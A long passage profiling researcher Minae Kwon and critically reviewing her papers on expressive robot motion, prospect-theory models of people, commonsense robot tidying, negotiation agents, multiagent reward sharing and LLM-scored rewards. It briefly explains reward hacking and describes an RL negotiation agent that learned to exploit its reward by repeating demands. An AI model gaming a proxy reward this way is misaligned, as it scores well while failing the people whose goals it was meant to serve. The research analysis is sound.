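# Minae Kwon: career and research on robots, negotiation and rewards from language models

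## Education, posts and collaborators

Minae Kwon is a computer scientist who studies how people can tell a machine what they want. Kwon published on human-robot interaction while at Cornell University, did a PhD at Stanford University from 2018 to 2023, and then joined the AI company Anthropic. Kwon is best known for *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023), written with Xie and colleagues. They trained software agents on scores from a large language model (LLM), a model that has learned from large amounts of text to continue or answer a written prompt. The user described the wanted behaviour in words, and the LLM scored the agent on whether it had behaved that way.

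On a personal home page, Kwon describes the goal of the research as "making AI systems easy to use for all humans" and asks whether people can communicate their objectives intuitively and whether researchers can train agents aligned with those objectives. Kwon places the work between reinforcement learning and human-AI interaction, with a heavy emphasis on studies with people and, more recently, on foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks.

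### Rewards, examples and prompts

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. An agent, which may be a robot or a piece of software, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, the training procedure adjusts the agent's policy, the rule for choosing an action in each situation, to increase the total reward it can expect. In the classical set-up, a designer writes the reward function, which determines the reward, by hand. This is easy for chess, where a win can be worth one point and a loss none. It is hard for most of what people care about, and the Wikipedia article *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* gives that difficulty as the reason for learning the reward from people instead. Designers usually end up writing a proxy reward, a stand-in for the real aim. An agent can then score well without doing what the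 designer intended, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, a cleaning robot that gets a point for every scrap it picks up could tip its own bin onto the floor and pick up the same scraps again.

Supervised learning (SL) needs no reward function. It trains a model on a set of examples until the model reproduces their labels or actions, so a bargaining program might learn by copying transcripts of human bargainers. But somebody has to collect the examples, and the model learns their faults as well as their strengths.

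Reinforcement learning from human feedback combines supervised learning and reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a variant of reinforcement learning that learns from human feedback instead of an engineered reward function. In a common version, people compare pairs of outputs, and supervised learning uses their comparisons to train a reward model that predicts which output a person would prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the agent, using those predictions as the reward. This method requires people to make a great many comparisons.

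A user can set an LLM a new task without training it further, either by describing the task (zero-shot prompting) or by adding a few worked examples (few-shot prompting). This made the 2023 reward paper possible. Kwon and colleagues wanted to train agents on objectives such as versatility or fairness, which are hard to express mathematically and expensive to teach with large sets of labels. The LLM's score is still a proxy reward, though, so reward hacking remains possible.

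### Cornell and Stanford

Little information is available about Kwon's time at Cornell. *Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018) describes how a robot can show through its movements what it is trying to do and why it cannot do it. The paper appeared at a human-robot interaction conference in Chicago in March 2018. Its byline lists Kwon at Cornell, with a Cornell email address, and co-authors Sandy Huang and Anca Dragan at the University of California, Berkeley. The entry *Minae Kwon* in a computer-science bibliography database also lists a 2016 paper from the same conference series and has three items from 2018, one of them a journal article. Web searches did not find which degree Kwon took at Cornell or the name of an adviser there. The byline does not identify an adviser either, since neither co-author was at Cornell.

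The *People* page of Stanford's Intelligent and Interactive Autonomous Systems Group (ILIAD) lists Kwon among the group's alumni as a computer science PhD student from 2018 to 2023. Dorsa Sadigh, an associate professor, leads the group and designs algorithms for AI agents and autonomous systems that have to interact safely and reliably with others, including people.

Kwon's first entries in Stanford ILIAD's *Publications*, from 2019 and 2020, are mainly about robots and the people who work with them. The 2021 entries include a paper on transferring what an RL agent learns on one task to another, and a paper on negotiation. By 2023, the entries focus on language models.

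Kwon worked on language from early on, however. Kwon was second author, after Robert Hawkins, of *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication*, which is about machines that keep adapting their language to the partner they are talking to. The other authors were Sadigh and the Stanford researcher Noah Goodman. A first version won the best paper award at a 2019 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and the full paper appeared in 2020 at a conference on computational language learning. Neither Kwon's publication list nor the lab's specifies what each author contributed.

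### Facebook, DeepMind and the dissertation

According to Kwon's home page, Kwon spent two periods in industry during the PhD. In summer 2021 Kwon was at Facebook AI Research, working on language agents for CICERO, a system that plays the board game Diplomacy. Players make and break alliances by talking to each other between moves, so a program that plays the game has to negotiate as well as plan. *Human-level Play in the Game of Diplomacy by Combining Language Models with Strategic Reasoning*, the paper on CICERO, appeared in *Science* in 2022. Kwon lists it under the collective name of the company's Diplomacy team "and others" without saying who built which part, so Kwon can safely be credited only with a summer's work on the language agents.

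Similar caution applies to *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, a 2022 preprint on how to assess language models as people use them. Kwon is twelfth of its 18 authors, with Mina Lee first and Percy Liang last.

In autumn 2022 Kwon joined DeepMind's Game Theory and Multiagent Team as an intern. A 2023 workshop paper by Kwon and six others is about aligning the incentives of several agents with a shared objective. One of the six, Kalesha Bullard, also co-wrote the reward paper, which the International Conference on Learning Representations accepted in January 2023.

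Kwon's dissertation, *Scaling human feedback* (Kwon, 2023), is the closest thing to Kwon's own summary of the PhD. In it, Kwon argues that AI systems depend on data that people produce, and that they need more of it, and more specialised data, as they take on more kinds of task. Giving demonstrations, stating preferences, designing an objective function and writing a good prompt are the usual ways to provide this data, and all of them require a lot from the user. Kwon's solution is to have the user supply only a description in words or a small dataset, which a foundation model then expands into detailed feedback.

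Three algorithms carry this out:

- An LLM takes the user's cheaply stated objective and supplies what is needed to train an RL agent, with no complex reward function and no large dataset.
- Where the starting objective is vague or biased, an algorithm chooses what to ask people, so that it needs fewer answers.
- An information-gathering algorithm does without human intervention altogether.

Kwon's abstract gives no titles, but these descriptions fit, in order, the reward paper, the 2021 negotiation paper and a 2023 paper on robots and common sense. Each approach clearly saves effort, but this is useful only if the model expands the user's few words into something the user would agree with. The experiments have to show that it does.

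Stanford ILIAD dates the dissertation to December 2023. Sadigh was the adviser, and Goodman and Diyi Yang sat on the committee.

### Collaborators and honours

Sadigh co-wrote most of the papers from the Stanford years. Kwon also wrote with Dragan while at Cornell and again in 2023, on the common-sense paper. Sadigh and Dragan had been publishing together since at least 2016, before Kwon reached Stanford, on autonomous cars that take account of how human drivers will react to them. Sadigh completed a PhD at Berkeley in 2017.

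Several of Kwon's other regular collaborators were fellow students in Sadigh's group. Siddharth Karamcheti worked with Kwon on the negotiation paper and the common-sense paper, and later became a research scientist at the Toyota Research Institute. Erdem Bıyık was second author of the 2020 paper on robots that work with risk-aware people, and later became an assistant professor at the University of Southern California. Hengyuan Hu, second author of the common-sense paper, is still on the group's list of current students, with human-AI collaboration and robotic manipulation as research interests. Mengxi Li shared first authorship with Kwon on a 2019 paper about leading and following in teams of people and robots.

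The 2020 paper with Bıyık received an honourable mention for best paper at that year's human-robot interaction conference. The DeepMind workshop paper was selected for a long talk and was a finalist for best paper. In August 2023 Kwon also announced being selected as an EECS Rising Star. EECS Rising Stars is an annual workshop, running since 2012, that prepares graduate students and postdocs for academic careers in electrical engineering and computer science. According to Northwestern Engineering's *Postdoc Ning Luo Selected for EECS Rising Stars Workshop*, the 2023 edition, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, invited 101 of its 290 applicants, or about one in three, which makes selection a real but fairly broad distinction. Kwon's next known post, however, was in industry.

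### Anthropic and the end of the public record

The only evidence that Kwon moved to Anthropic is Stanford ILIAD's alumni entry, which ends "(Next: Anthropic)". There is little reason to doubt it, since a lab is likely to know where its graduates go. But the entry covers only Kwon's first step after Stanford, and it gives no job title, team or starting date. Web and news searches turn up no Anthropic paper with Kwon's name on it and no statement of a present role, at Anthropic or anywhere else. The public record doesn't show whether Kwon is doing unpublished work at Anthropic or has since left.

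The other records disagree in ways that are mostly easy to explain. A copy of Kwon's home page from October 2025 still lists Kwon as a PhD student at Stanford, and its latest news item is the Rising Stars announcement of August 2023. Given the dissertation and the alumni entry, the page is out of date. The bibliography database entry *Minae Kwon*, in a copy from November 2024, lists at least 15 papers between 2016 and 2023 and none later, whereas Stanford ILIAD lists two papers with Kwon's name at a robotics conference in May 2024. Both were already available as preprints in 2023, and one was later retitled from *Toward Grounded Social Reasoning* to *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning*. The 2024 dates therefore don't indicate research begun after Stanford, and no known paper of Kwon's reports any.

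Finding all of Kwon's papers requires combining the lists. Her home page leaves out the negotiation paper and everything from before Stanford. The lab's list leaves out CICERO, the DeepMind paper and the study of human-language model interaction, none of which lists Sadigh as an author.

Web searches found no public statement by Kwon on AI risk or governance. The closest is a phrase on the home page about agents "aligned with those objectives", meaning the objectives of the person using the system. The phrase describes a research aim and is too little to infer a position on how dangerous AI is or how governments should regulate it. If Kwon has expressed such views publicly, they are most likely to be on the Twitter account or in the recorded talks on individual papers linked from the home page.

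## Experiments with people and robots

People who work beside a robot need to understand what it is doing, and the robot's software needs to predict what they will do. Kwon worked on both problems, and later on getting a robot to act sensibly without detailed instructions. The three main studies all use human judgement as the standard, so their results depend heavily on how many people took part and exactly what the researchers asked them.

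### Showing what a robot cannot do

In the 2018 paper on robot incapability, Kwon and colleagues asked whether a robot could use movement alone to show both what it was trying to do and why it failed. If a robot arm grips a cup that is too heavy and simply stops, an onlooker can't tell whether it was about to lift, push or tip the cup, or whether its battery has run out. Earlier automatic methods had the robot repeat the failing action. The new method adds an "attempt", in which the hand stays on the cup while the rest of the body makes the movement the hand would have made, so the elbow rises when the robot can't lift the cup.

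An optimisation program produces this movement. It starts from x_f, the position where the hand gets stuck, and x_d, the position the hand would have reached. It then searches for the trajectory ξ, a sequence of arm configurations from ξ₀ to ξ_T, that minimises

c(ξ; x_f, x_d) + s · Σ ‖ξₜ₊₁ − ξₜ‖²

The hand must stay at x_f throughout, and the robot must not hit anything. The first term, c, measures how much the movement differs from the successful one. The second term penalises large jumps between consecutive steps, and s sets the weight given to smoothness.

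Choosing c is the hard part, and Kwon and colleagues compared three versions. The first copied the change in the arm's configuration that success would have produced, but with the heavy cup this moved the elbow down. The second moved each part of the arm as it would have moved in a successful attempt, but when the task was to push an immovable shelf, the robot swung to the left. The third, which worked best, made the elbow, shoulder and base all imitate the hand's missing movement, x_d − x_f. The elbow then moved up with the cup, and the whole body moved towards the shelf.

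This version also needs a way to compare a body part's movement, v₁, with the hand's intended movement, v₂. The researchers chose −‖v₁‖ ‖v₂‖ (cos φ)^k, where φ is the angle between the two. The formula favours big movements, which people notice, and a larger k makes direction matter more. With an ordinary squared distance, the robot barely moved when it was supposed to be pushing. Up to this point, only the researchers had judged the movements, picking the best combination by inspecting simulations of two tasks.

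They then showed online participants videos of a simulated robot. In two pilots of 60 people each, participants preferred a fast attempt followed by a slower return, and preferred three repetitions to one. The main study had 120 participants and five tasks: lifting the cup, opening a locked cabinet, turning a locked door handle, and pushing a shelf forwards or sideways. For each task, 12 people saw the new movement and 12 saw the robot repeat its failed action, with the same timing and number of repetitions.

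With the new movement, 95% of participants picked the correct goal, compared with 60% with repeated failure. The gain was largest for the two pushing tasks, probably because a hand closing around a cup already suggests lifting. Participants found the cause harder to identify. They ranked five possible causes, and the average rank of the correct one improved from 3.02 to 1.98. One of the other four was that the robot wasn't strong enough, and the movement doesn't distinguish a weak arm from a heavy cup. When participants saw both robots, they rated the expressive one more trustworthy and were more willing to work with it.

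This is good evidence that the movement works better than repeated failure, but repeated failure is a weak baseline. The study had no comparison with a robot that says "this is too heavy", which would be the obvious solution for a robot with a loudspeaker. Participants explained the failure they saw, but the study didn't ask them to predict what else the robot could or couldn't do, even though it was motivated by people overestimating robots' abilities. The method also only works when the hand can't get to where it needs to go, so it doesn't help a robot that fails to grasp or see an object.

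### Predicting people who play it safe

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, took the opposite side of the problem and asked how a robot should predict people who face a risk. Roboticists often model people as noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose the option with the highest expected reward but make random errors. If R(a) is the expected reward of action a, the probability that a person chooses it is

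P(a) = exp(θ · R(a)) / Σ exp(θ · R(a′))

where the sum covers every available action. At θ = 0 the person chooses at random, and as θ grows the person picks the best option more and more reliably. A blog post about the study from the Stanford AI Lab explains the drawback: no value of θ ever makes an inferior option the most likely choice. If most people choose the worse of two options, the closest this model can get is 50:50.

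The proposed replacement comes from behavioural economics. Cumulative Prospect Theory, which Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, set out and tested, describes how people distort both amounts and probabilities. Kwon and colleagues kept the formula above but replaced R(a) with the reward as the person perceives it:

R_CPT(a) = π₁ · v(R₁) + π₂ · v(R₂) + …

Here R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards of the possible outcomes. The function v is R^α for gains and −λ(−R)^β for losses. An α below 1 means that an extra dollar matters less to someone who is already getting a lot, and a λ above 1 means that losses hurt more than equal gains please. The weights π come from a curve that, for gains, is

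w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Losses have a curve of the same shape with its own parameter, δ. When γ is below 1, the curve for gains raises small probabilities and lowers large ones. The theory is "cumulative" because it ranks the outcomes before weighting them. A gain's weight is the increase in w when its probability is added to the total probability of all better outcomes.

The paper's example is a choice between a sure $100 and an 80% chance of $130. The gamble has an expected value of $104, so a noisily rational person would lean towards it. Tversky and Kahneman estimated the parameters from 25 people, and their median values for gains were 0.88 for α and 0.61 for γ. With those values, the sure sum is worth 100^0.88, or about 57.5. The $130 is worth about 72.5, but the probability curve gives the 80% chance a weight of about 0.61, so the gamble is worth only about 44. The sure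 sum wins mainly because of this distorted probability. With a weight of 0.8, the gamble would be worth about 58 and would narrowly win.

#### The yellow light

The driving study tested the two models on 30 online participants, who imagined returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket, while stopping would make them late and bring a different fine. The chance of the light turning red was either 5% or 95%. The researchers also varied how much participants knew about that chance and whether they had to answer within eight seconds.

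In every condition, most participants chose to stop. This was the better choice when the chance of a red light was 95%, but accelerating had the higher expected reward when it was 5%. When one option was far better, participants chose it in 93% of trials, so they weren't answering carelessly. Both models fitted the 95% case about equally well, but Cumulative Prospect Theory fitted the 5% case much better. In the fitted model, drivers exaggerated both the chance of a red light and the penalty for running it.

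The result is unsurprising. In each condition, the models had to match only one number, the share of people who stopped, and the researchers scored them on the same answers they had used to fit them. A model that can make the worse option the favourite will match that number, unlike one stuck at 50:50. The very small p-values add little, since they appear to come from comparing 30 random draws of each model's parameters rather than 30 drivers. A simpler explanation for the stopping is that drivers may judge the odds correctly but stop at a yellow light because running a red one is dangerous and illegal, which the ticket doesn't capture.

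In a more convincing experiment, described in the paper's appendix, 17 people played two maze games with uncertain rewards. The researchers fitted both models to each person's moves in one game and used them to predict that person's moves in the other. Cumulative Prospect Theory still did better (p < 0.05). The players took some risks and avoided others. In one choice, 12 of the 17 passed up a certain 2 points for a 5% chance of 25. In another, 15 gave up a higher expected reward to avoid a 5% chance of losing 10.

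#### Stacking cups

In the cup-stacking study, a person and a robot arm built a tower from five cups. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable one was quicker to build and earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time. The unstable tower was worth 21 points on average, slightly more than the stable one, so the noisily rational model predicted that people would build it.

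In an online version, 50 people watched videos of a stable tower and a less stable one, and a large majority chose the stable one. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, the share in preliminary studies was 84%. Ten people from Stanford then worked with the real arm. After ten practice rounds, each built one tower with a robot using the noisily rational model and one with a robot using Cumulative Prospect Theory. They chose the stable tower 75% of the time. The noisily rational robot often reached for the cup that the person wanted and had to replan. With the Cumulative Prospect Theory robot, the pair finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance (both p < 0.05). The researchers treated the shorter distance as a sign of safety, because interference forced the arm into longer paths. Participants also rated this robot as more efficient, but their preference for working with it was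 not quite statistically significant.

The lab study shows that a robot does better when it predicts what people actually do, but it gives less support to Cumulative Prospect Theory. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, the theory predicts the wrong choice here. It weights the 20% chance as about 26%, which makes the unstable tower worth about 15.7 and the stable one about 14. The robot predicted correctly because the researchers had fitted the parameters to people's choices in this kind of task. A robot that only counted how many earlier builders chose the stable tower would probably have reached for the same cup, but the study didn't include one. The "mistake" the robot corrected for was also small, since choosing the stable tower lowers the average score by one point out of 21.

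Kwon and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. The robot needs information about the rewards and probabilities that the person faces, which it often won't have outside a laboratory. The extra parameters can also cause overfitting when there is little data about the person.

### Tidying a desk with common sense

Fitting a model to people's choices requires collecting those choices first. By 2023, an LLM's general knowledge of what people consider appropriate could serve as a rough substitute. *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* (Kwon, Hu and colleagues, 2023) begins with a robot that has to tidy a desk with an elaborate Lego sports car on it. Most people would leave the car alone but take apart a few blocks that a toddler had stuck together. An LLM can make that distinction if it has a good description of the object, but the robot's camera may show only part of a car behind a bag.

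The system therefore collects the missing details before it acts. It starts with a photograph of the whole surface and a list of the objects on it. For each object, the LLM (GPT-4) reasons about how to tidy it and produces a yes-or-no question that a photograph could answer, such as whether the car is made of Lego. The LLM then chooses whether to photograph the object from the front, back, left, right or top. The robot takes the close-up, and a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, outputs "yes", "no" or "unknown". The system can repeat these steps, adding each answer to the information it already has. Finally, the LLM picks one of several ways to tidy the object.

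To test this, the researchers built a benchmark called MessySurfaces. They recruited 51 people to photograph cluttered surfaces, mostly office desks, and collected images of 70 surfaces and 308 objects. An LLM wrote five options for each object, each pairing a possible state with an action. For a cup, one option was that it was clean and empty and should be left alone, and another was that it had a drink in it and should go on a coaster. Five annotators looked at all the photographs and chose the best option for each object, and the majority choice was treated as correct. The annotators agreed with each other only 67% of the time on average.

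The researchers ran the system for five rounds of questions, once with a vision-language model called InstructBLIP and once with people answering in its place. Averaged over the two, it beat three simpler versions by very different margins:

| Simpler version | Advantage of the full system | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| No questions, only the names of the objects | 27.7% | Yes (p < 0.01) |
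| Close-ups, but purely factual questions (such as a cup's colour) | 5% | No |
| Questions, but only the original wide photograph | 6% | No |

The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 12.9%, is the mean of these three numbers, and most of it comes from the first. That comparison is also the easiest to do well on, since a system given only the word "cup" can't tell a clean cup from a full one. The case for close-ups is therefore weaker than the average suggests, though other results do support it. People judged that 35.5% more of the questions were answerable from the LLM's chosen angle than from the wide photograph. The better of two InstructBLIP variants answered 52.0% of questions correctly from the wide photograph and 56.3% from the chosen angle. But it scored 56.7% from the front, so always photographing objects from the front would have worked just as well.

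A human who could see every photograph also did worse on the benchmark than the researchers expected. They suspected that some questions had no single right answer, such as how much dust makes a keyboard dirty. To check, they took questions that the human and the system had both got wrong in the same way, and asked a participant what preference might explain the "correct" answer. Adding these preferences to the prompt improved accuracy by 86% on seven questions, presumably by correcting six of them. That isn't very surprising, because the participant wrote the preferences to account for the disagreement, but it fits the suspicion that the benchmark sometimes measures the taste of a majority of five annotators rather than common sense.

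The test on a real robot avoided this problem by using 11 objects for which the sensible action was clear, including a Lego model of an Italian sports car. The full system beat the simpler versions by between 13.5% and 18%, which on 11 objects means one or two more correct decisions. When a person answered the questions about the images, the system did as well as a human. The researchers had given the robot the objects' positions and programmed its movements by hand, so the test measured how well it decided what to do, not how well it found or handled objects. The robot also couldn't open a box or move clutter to get a better look.

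Kwon was also fourth of eight authors on *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023), a related paper about robots that learn from verbal corrections. Its system, DROC, used GPT-4 to work out whether a correction concerned the plan ("open the drawer first") or the movement ("a bit to the right"), and to save whatever might help with later tasks. In the first round, DROC needed less than half as many corrections as an existing method that treats each correction as a new instruction. However, three of the authors gave the corrections themselves, so the result may not hold for people who don't know how the system works.

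## Negotiation agents trained in simulation

The robots in Kwon's experiments shared a goal with the people they worked with. Negotiators' goals overlap only in part, and an agent that pushes too hard for its own interests may get nothing if the other side walks away. Kwon studied this problem in a 2021 paper on bargaining, then in a 2023 paper on groups of agents whose separate rewards work against a common goal. The agents in both papers were trained in simulation, but only those in the first were also tested with people.

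### Deal or No Deal

The bargaining game comes from *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017). Two players divide a set of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player sees only their own values for the items, which total 10 points for the whole set. At the end, each player states the division they think they agreed on. If the statements differ, or there is no deal, both score zero.

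The 2023 reward paper by Kwon and colleagues contains a useful example, with one book, one hat and three balls. Alice values the hat at 7, each ball at 1 and the book at 0. Bob values the hat at 7, the book at 3 and the balls at 0. These are four of the possible divisions:

| Alice takes | Bob takes | Alice's score | Bob's score | Pareto-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book, two balls | Hat, one ball | 2 | 7 | No |
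| Three balls | Book, hat | 3 | 10 | Yes |
| Hat, three balls | Book | 10 | 3 | Yes |
| Hat | Book, three balls | 7 | 3 | No |

An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off. The 2–7 deal is not Pareto-optimal because Alice holds a book that only Bob wants, and Bob holds a ball that only Alice wants. If they swap, the score becomes 3–10 and both gain. The hat is the only item both players want, so 3–10 and 10–3 are the only Pareto-optimal divisions.

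The measure therefore detects waste but not unfairness. Moving from 2–7 to 3–10 widens the gap between the players from five points to seven, and the most even divisions available, such as 7–3, aren't Pareto-optimal. Lewis and colleagues rightly interpret a low Pareto score as a sign of inefficient bargaining, but the 2021 paper also describes a high score as a sign of more equitable bargaining, which doesn't follow.

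### Why agents give in or badger

Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 negotiations between online workers and used supervised learning to train an agent to imitate them. The agent was too willing to compromise, probably in large part because it copied workers who had good reason to settle quickly. They earned 15 cents per negotiation and only 5 cents more for a perfect score.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to improve the agent's score, having it practice against a fixed copy of the supervised agent. They kept the copy fixed because the agents' language drifted away from English when both were learning. The new agent averaged 7.1 points to this partner's 4.2 and reached a deal 89.9% of the time. It did worse against people, averaging 4.3 points to their 5.0 and reaching a deal only 67.3% of the time. The supervised agent had averaged 4.7 against people, so the extra training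 made it slightly worse at bargaining with them. People often took zero points rather than give in to an opponent that kept rephrasing the same demand.

Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*, blamed the practice partner for this badgering. The other two authors were Sadigh and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar. They call the learning agent Alice and its partner Bob. After a negotiation, each of Alice's moves x_t receives the reward

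R(x_t) = γ^(T−t) · (r_A − μ)

Here r_A is Alice's final score, μ is the average score so far and T is the length of the negotiation. The discount γ is below 1, so later moves count for more. Bob's score doesn't appear in the formula. If Alice repeats a demand until Bob gives in, every repetition earns credit. A sensible partner would refuse, leaving Alice with nothing, but Bob's training data contain few such demands and it has no good reply to them, so Alice learns to keep repeating them.

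In one sample negotiation, an agent trained this way repeatedly demanded all five items while its opponent kept asking for the book and two hats, and both got nothing. The agent valued every item, so the 10–0 deal it demanded would have been Pareto-optimal. The negotiation counts as a failure only in the agreement rate.

A common remedy is to alternate reinforcement learning with further supervised learning on the original examples. This keeps the agent close to human behaviour, but the agent also relearns the faults in the data. In one negotiation with a person, an agent trained this way gave away everything as soon as the person asked, including a ball worth six points to the agent and nothing to the person.

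### Training the partner as well

Kwon and colleagues instead had Bob improve during training:

1. Alice practises against Bob. Each negotiation gets a novelty score, s = min log p(x_t | earlier moves, Alice's items and values), where p is the probability that Bob's model gives to Alice's move. The minimum picks out Alice's most surprising move, and a lower score means a more novel negotiation.
2. The 500 most novel negotiations go to an expert, who takes over Bob's side and bargains with Alice to the end.
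3. These negotiations join the training data, and Bob retrains on the enlarged set.
4. Alice goes back to practising against the new Bob, and the cycle repeats.

Alice's reward formula stays the same, and Alice never trains on the expert's answers. Badgering no longer raises Alice's reward because Bob has learned to disagree or end the talks.

To test the method, the researchers started the agents on deliberately poor data, using human negotiations in which fewer than half of the moves were unique. They measured advantage (Alice's average score minus the partner's), the share of deals that were Pareto-optimal, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal. The table shows the agents' results against the simulated expert over 20 training runs. The paper plots the three main measures as curves, so they are described here in words.

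| Training | Advantage | Pareto-optimality | Agreement | Highest possible joint score | Equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Low | High | High | 7% | 8% |
| Mixed | Low | High | High | 6% | 7% |
| Targeted method | High | Middling | Middling | 4% | 5% |
| Reinforcement | Highest | Lowest | Lowest | 3% | 4% |

In simulation, the method was a compromise between standard supervised and reinforcement learning. Its agent earned more for itself than the supervised agent and reached more Pareto-optimal outcomes than the reinforcement-learning agent. The abstract says the method finds "higher-reward and more Pareto-optimal solutions" than the two standard approaches, which suggests that it beat both on both measures.

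It is less clear whether simpler methods could strike the same balance. Kwon and colleagues varied how often the mixed agent went back to supervised learning, and every version with a better Pareto score had a poor advantage. But they tested only intervals of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 4,085 negotiations, the last of which is almost pure reinforcement learning. An interval between 8 and 4,085 might have done as well as the targeted method. They also tried adding a reward bonus for Pareto-optimal deals. This produced more deals, but a smaller share were Pareto-optimal, possibly because an all-or-nothing bonus gives the agent too little to learn from.

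#### Against people

The researchers then recruited 101 people online, each of whom negotiated with the new agent, the three baselines and the expert in random order. The pattern was similar, with the new agent having a higher advantage than the mixed one and making more Pareto-optimal deals than the reinforcement-learning one. However, all five agents, including the expert, scored lower on average than the people they faced.

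In a survey after each negotiation, participants rated the new agent and the mixed agent the fairest and most effective, and said they would want either one to represent them. They also rated the new agent the biggest pushover and the easiest opponent. These ratings are hard to interpret, since people may call an opponent fair after beating it.

#### The expert and the missing language

The "expert" was a supervised model trained on the full human dataset, from which the researchers had drawn the poor dataset. The targeted method therefore had indirect access to better data than the other methods, and in simulation it was also tested against the same model that had supplied its extra examples. The test with people removed only the second advantage.

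A fairer comparison would give a rival the same number of expert answers on randomly chosen negotiations. Kwon and colleagues did this only in side experiments. Choosing novel negotiations gave a higher advantage when agents started with no data, but random choice worked better when the starting data were closer to the full dataset.

They hoped to use human experts eventually, but didn't do so in this paper. They estimated that 50 people could provide 500 answers in about ten minutes, which seems practical. Real people might well train a tougher Bob, since the participants bargained harder than the simulated expert.

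The agents also negotiated without words, and could only propose a division, insist on one, agree, disagree or end the negotiation. This let the researchers study strategy without the garbled language that reinforcement learning can produce. But an agent limited to these moves can't give a reason or appeal to fairness, as people often do in the salary talks and legal settlements that the paper uses as examples. LLMs have since made such restrictions less necessary. The 2026 template for human-agent bargaining from ANAC, a competition for negotiating agents, lets entrants edit their agents' prompts and test them against people.

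### Sharing rewards in a group

During the DeepMind internship, Kwon worked on a version of the problem without bargaining. In *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives* (2023), Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues asked how to adjust the rewards of agents that already have their own goals so that the group achieves a new goal. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) describes this fit between individual and collective objectives as a distinct notion of alignment.

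One of the paper's examples is Braess's paradox, a traffic puzzle. Four drivers can choose between two routes. Each route has a narrow road that takes 10 minutes for every car on it, and a wide road that always takes 45 minutes. With two drivers on each route, everyone's trip takes 65 minutes. Then an instant shortcut opens that lets drivers use both narrow roads and skip the wide ones. A narrow road never takes more than 40 minutes, which is still faster than a wide one, so every driver gains by switching, whatever the others do. Once all four have switched, everyone's trip takes 80 minutes. Each driver is doing exactly what the designer asked, so this isn't reward hacking.

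The proposed solution is for agents to share their rewards. The paper works with losses, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Each agent divides its own loss among the group, and training adjusts the shares. With three agents, the first might end up minimising

0.9ℓ₁ + 0.3ℓ₂ + 0.5ℓ₃

where ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ are the original losses. In the standard version, each agent's shares add up to one, so the group can move losses around but can't create or destroy them. The learning procedure, D3C, came from earlier work by co-author Ian Gemp and others, who used it to minimise the group's total loss. Kwon and colleagues replaced the total with other goals.

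#### What sharing can't reach

Sharing can't achieve every goal, as the researchers proved for a two-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player picks a level of cooperation between 0 and 1, and the losses are

ℓ₁ = x₁² + (x₂ − 1)² and ℓ₂ = x₂² + (x₁ − 1)²

A selfish player always chooses 0. If both do so, each loses 1, whereas both would lose only ½ if they chose ½. Suppose player 1 keeps a share a of its own loss and player 2 keeps a share b. Minimising the mixed losses then gives

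x₁ = (1 − b) / (1 + a − b) and x₂ = (1 − a) / (1 + b − a)

Both values are below ½ when a + b is more than 1 and above ½ when it is less than 1. So sharing cannot make one player cooperate a lot and the other only a little. Letting players discard part of a loss removes this restriction. Sharing is also useless when all the agents already have the same reward, since mixing identical rewards changes nothing.

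#### Traffic and apples

In the traffic simulation, the researchers trained the group on four goals: short commutes, equal commutes, both together, and low carbon emissions under a made-up formula. Training on a goal usually gave the best result on that goal, but training on both short and equal commutes gave shorter commutes than training on short commutes alone. Training only on equality or only on emissions made commutes longer.

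The harder test was Clean Up, a game in which seven agents earn rewards by eating apples. The apples stop growing if a nearby river gets too dirty, but cleaning it earns nothing. When every agent's reward is the group's total, two or three agents clean all the time while the others eat. Kwon and colleagues wanted a fairer arrangement that was just as productive. With reward sharing and a goal that combined total reward and equality, the group earned about as much as in this baseline and divided it much more equally. When the goal was only equality or only total reward, the rewards were fairly equal but the harvests were poor.

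These agents also did well with unfamiliar partners, including bots that took turns cleaning and bots that never cleaned. Their average score was the highest, above even that of agents trained on the test scenarios themselves. The researchers had intended the latter score as an upper limit, so the agents trained on the test scenarios probably hadn't learned the best strategy. The researchers suspected that the higher-scoring agents did well because they had learned to take turns, but didn't test this. The Clean Up results are promising but tentative, because they come from only three training runs.

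In a later paper, *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues leave the rewards unchanged and instead adjust the gradients, which determine how training changes each agent.

In the 2023 paper, the researchers also had to write each group goal as a formula. They suggested that users might one day describe the goal in ordinary language, and that a reward model trained on human or AI feedback could then score the group's behaviour.

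## A language model as the source of reward

In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie, Bullard and Sadigh had already let users describe a single agent's goal in words. Their motivating example is an agent that negotiates a salary. A working mother who needs a livable wage may want a stubborn agent, while a new hire who cares about getting on with the company may want a versatile one. Either user could put "stubborn" or "versatile", or a few examples of that behavior, into a prompt, and an LLM's answers would serve as the reward.

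### From prompt to reward

The user writes their part of the prompt once, before training starts. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The agent plays an episode, such as one negotiation, and a small program turns the result into text.
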